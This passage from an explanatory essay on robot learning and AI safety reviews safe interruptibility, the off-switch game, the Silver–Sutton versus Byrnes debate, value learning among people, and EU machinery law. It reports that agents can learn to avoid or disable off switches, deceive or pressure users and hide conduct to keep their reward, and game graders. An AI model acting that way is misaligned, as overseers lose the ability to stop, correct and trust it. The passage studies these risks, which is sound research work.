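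A robot could learn to disable its stop button for the same reason. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the problem to several agents learning together, points out that the difficulty is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the button, not installing one. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

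Whether an agent has this property depends on a small detail of its learning rule. Q-learning, the method of the block robot, and a close relative called Sarsa both update the value of an action towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa target = r + γ × (value of the action the agent actually takes next)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the warehouse robot has just gone outside, which earns nothing in itself. Carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. On half its trips, the supervisor presses a button that makes it stop. Q-learning always uses the value of carrying, so going outside is worth 0.9. Sarsa uses 0.9 on half the trips and 0 on the others, an average of 0.45. If sorting boxes is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot will keep going out and the Sarsa robot will stay in. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain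 conditions, and explained that a simple change can make Sarsa safely interruptible too.

Predicting interruptions accurately makes the problem worse. In another of their examples, an agent can earn a reward of 1 per step by passing through a place where an operator can interrupt it, or 0.9 per step by staying away. With a discount factor γ of 0.5 and no interruptions, passing through is worth 2 in total and staying away is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, passing through is worth no more than 1.75, so an agent that takes this into account will always avoid the place where the operator can interrupt it.

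#### Conditions on the proof

The result depends on how the robot is interrupted. In Orseau and Armstrong's setup, the button temporarily replaces the robot's choice of action, so the learning rule treats stopping as the robot's own decision. If a person instead carries the robot indoors, the learning rule treats this as something that happened to the robot while it was outside, and Q-learning will lower the value of going out just as Sarsa does.

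The proof also requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if the button always works. The chance that a press takes effect therefore has to start lower and rise towards 1. One schedule that satisfies the proof is

chance that a press works = 1 − c / √(number of visits to this situation)

With c at 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% of the time after 10,000. A smaller c makes the button more reliable from the start but slows the robot's exploration. A stop button that fails one time in ten may be acceptable in a simulator but would be unsafe beside a heavy machine.

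Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have chosen the right reward. Their method keeps interruptions from distorting what the robot learns, which also means that the robot learns nothing from being interrupted. If it has acquired a misgeneralized goal, it will resume pursuing that goal as soon as the interruption ends.

#### Interruptions in a fleet

Neither of these proofs covers the fleet systems, which learn in more complicated ways. Wang and colleagues let people take over when a robot needs correcting, and store what the person did as ordinary experience. An attempt a person rescued earns the same reward as one the robot completed alone, so a robot could come to value situations in which people step in. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to rule this out as well, since an agent that seeks interruptions is no more useful than one that avoids them.

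Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding interrupted attempts is also likely to bias learning. This could happen to a policy that imitates successful attempts, like that of the 96 robots. Suppose the robots go round a table to the left or the right equally often, and operators stop half of those going left because people are sitting there. If the software discards the stopped attempts, it will store two successes on the right for every one on the left. A policy that copies these proportions will go right 67% of the time, rising to 80% after a second round and 89% after a third. The robots would learn to avoid the place where people stop them, even with no record of being stopped and no reward for avoiding it.

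### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a human's press of a robot's off switch as information about what the human wants, which the robot would miss if it ignored the interruption. The robot in the paper tries to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

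Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 − 4), and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows which case it is will allow the good action and switch the robot off before the bad one, so deferring to the human is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 over acting at once by leaving the switch alone, because the human prevents the bad outcome.

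The advantage disappears if the robot is certain. A robot that is sure the action is worth +10 expects 10 whether it acts or defers to a human who never makes mistakes. If it thinks the human might make one, it does better by disabling the switch:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a human who is never wrong | Deferring to a human who is wrong 10% of the time |
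|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the stakes are equal, as they are here, a robot that leans towards acting should defer as long as the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find the same trade-off. They accept that a robot should sometimes overrule people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

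As a robot learns more about what people want, it becomes more confident and has less to gain from deferring to them. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But an agent trained only on game levels where the coin is at the right-hand end could become very confident that people want it to run to the right. It would then have little reason to let people stop it when they should.

The game also assumes that the robot wants to serve people, which none of the robots described earlier does. A homeostatic agent acts to reduce its own drive, so it learns nothing about whether relief is worth having when a person switches it off. Even a robot that does want to serve people gains nothing by deferring to them unless it believes they press the button for good reasons rather than at random.

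### Agents that learn mainly from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, argue that systems trained on human data cannot go far beyond what people already know. They propose that future agents learn mostly from their own actions, over months or years, and be rewarded according to the consequences. Someone who has eaten a cake, for example, can report how it tastes, but an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess.

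People would still influence the goal. If a user wanted to get fitter, a neural network could combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. Silver and Sutton think agents that keep learning could be safer in some ways, because they could notice that people are unhappy and change their behaviour, and people could correct a faulty reward step by step before it did much harm. They acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents acted alone for long periods.

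Strong evidence shows that agents can go beyond their human examples by learning from experience. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. After their initial teaching, the 96 robots also improved from their own actions, and they ended up succeeding more often than the people who operated the same robots by remote control. Silver and Sutton offer an argument, but no experiment, for the claim that people could correct the reward in time.

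Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns as brains do, disputes that argument in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He accepts that such agents could become very capable, and this worries him. An agent whose reward depends on a user's reported satisfaction can increase that reward by helping the user, but also by deceiving or pressuring them. A capable agent would also realise that people might change its reward if they noticed, so it would have a reason to hide what it was doing or stop them, and gradual correction would fail when it was most needed.

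Byrnes has no experiment with a long-lived agent of this kind either. He reasons from how reinforcement learning works and from known cases of systems exploiting their rewards. Some results described earlier support him, such as the agents that could reset their own needs and mostly stopped solving their task, and the late version of o3 whose honesty depended on what it believed about its grader. The CoinRun agent complicates his argument because it didn't pursue its reward at all. An agent trained on user satisfaction might likewise end up with some other goal, which might not be any safer.

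The off-switch game helps clarify where Silver and Sutton disagree with Byrnes. Silver and Sutton's hope is reasonable if the agent treats a complaint as evidence that it has misunderstood what people want. But if the agent's goal is the satisfaction score itself, it learns from a complaint only that the score is low, and Byrnes's fear is reasonable. Silver and Sutton's proposal specifies where the reward comes from, but that doesn't determine which of these agents training would produce.

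### Raising robots among people

Some researchers hope that robots could learn values more like children, who don't learn them from a satisfaction score. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a difference between people and current robots. People first learn how the world works by acting in it, and language builds on that knowledge, whereas many robots start from a language model, to which engineers add vision and movement.

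Pezzulo and colleagues argue that people also learn much of what they know by doing things with others, which is how a child comes to share their understanding of objects, words, emotions and norms. They suggest that robots trained through continuous interaction with people could develop an understanding "embedded in human world models and values", which might make them safer and easier to communicate with. They draw their evidence from neuroscience and psychology, report no experiment with a robot, and say it is unclear which features of living things an AI system would need.

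The main difficulty is that a robot may lack something a child brings to its upbringing. Pezzulo and colleagues themselves explain that people care about others and follow ethical rules because of bodily and emotional systems that support empathy and attachment. Byrnes, writing about reward, similarly thinks that human kindness depends on innate social drives and that nobody yet knows how to write them into a machine. Pezzulo and colleagues do suggest giving robots mechanisms similar to the human ones, so their proposal doesn't rely on contact with people alone.

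The experiments with simulated animals and agents also suggest that being around others is not enough to make an agent care about them. The virtual chicks and fish learned whom to stay near, but not what their companions valued. In Yoshida and Man's food game, agents learned to help a hungry partner only after the designers made the partner's need count in the agents' own reward. Raising a robot among people might likewise refine a concern for others that its designers had already built in.

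To test the stronger claim, researchers could place identical robots in two groups of households with different customs, such as whether to knock before entering a room, and give no reward for following them. They would then move all the robots to a new household where nobody showed them what to do. If each robot kept to the custom of its first household, it would have learned a norm from the people it lived with. To show that it shared the value behind the norm, it would also have to respect people's privacy in situations where knocking was irrelevant.

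### What EU machinery law requires

The European Union has already written rules for machines that change after people buy them. Its Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers robots among many other machines, and some of its safety requirements concern "self-evolving behaviour", which includes behaviour that a machine learns in use:

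- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the hazards that it can foresee from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
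- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep those data for a year.

An independent body must also assess safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve. An example would be a learned system that decides when a robot arm should stop for a person.

The regulation therefore allows a robot to keep learning, but only within limits the manufacturer has set beforehand. This fits designs that keep the safety limits fixed and let the policy change inside them. The requirement is harder to meet for a fleet that receives a new policy every few dozen training steps, because the manufacturer has to foresee where those updates could lead. Record-keeping also matters more for such a fleet. Robots in the 96-robot fleet could be running different versions of the policy at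 the same time, so the system labelled every action with the version that produced it. Without such labels, an investigator might not be able to tell which policy caused an accident.

These requirements address hazards, so they don't cover most learned preferences. A care robot that spent more time with one resident than another would not breach its movement space. But the regulation also requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress that working alongside a machine can cause, and a robot that kept searching its new home for its previous owner might raise a question under that rule.
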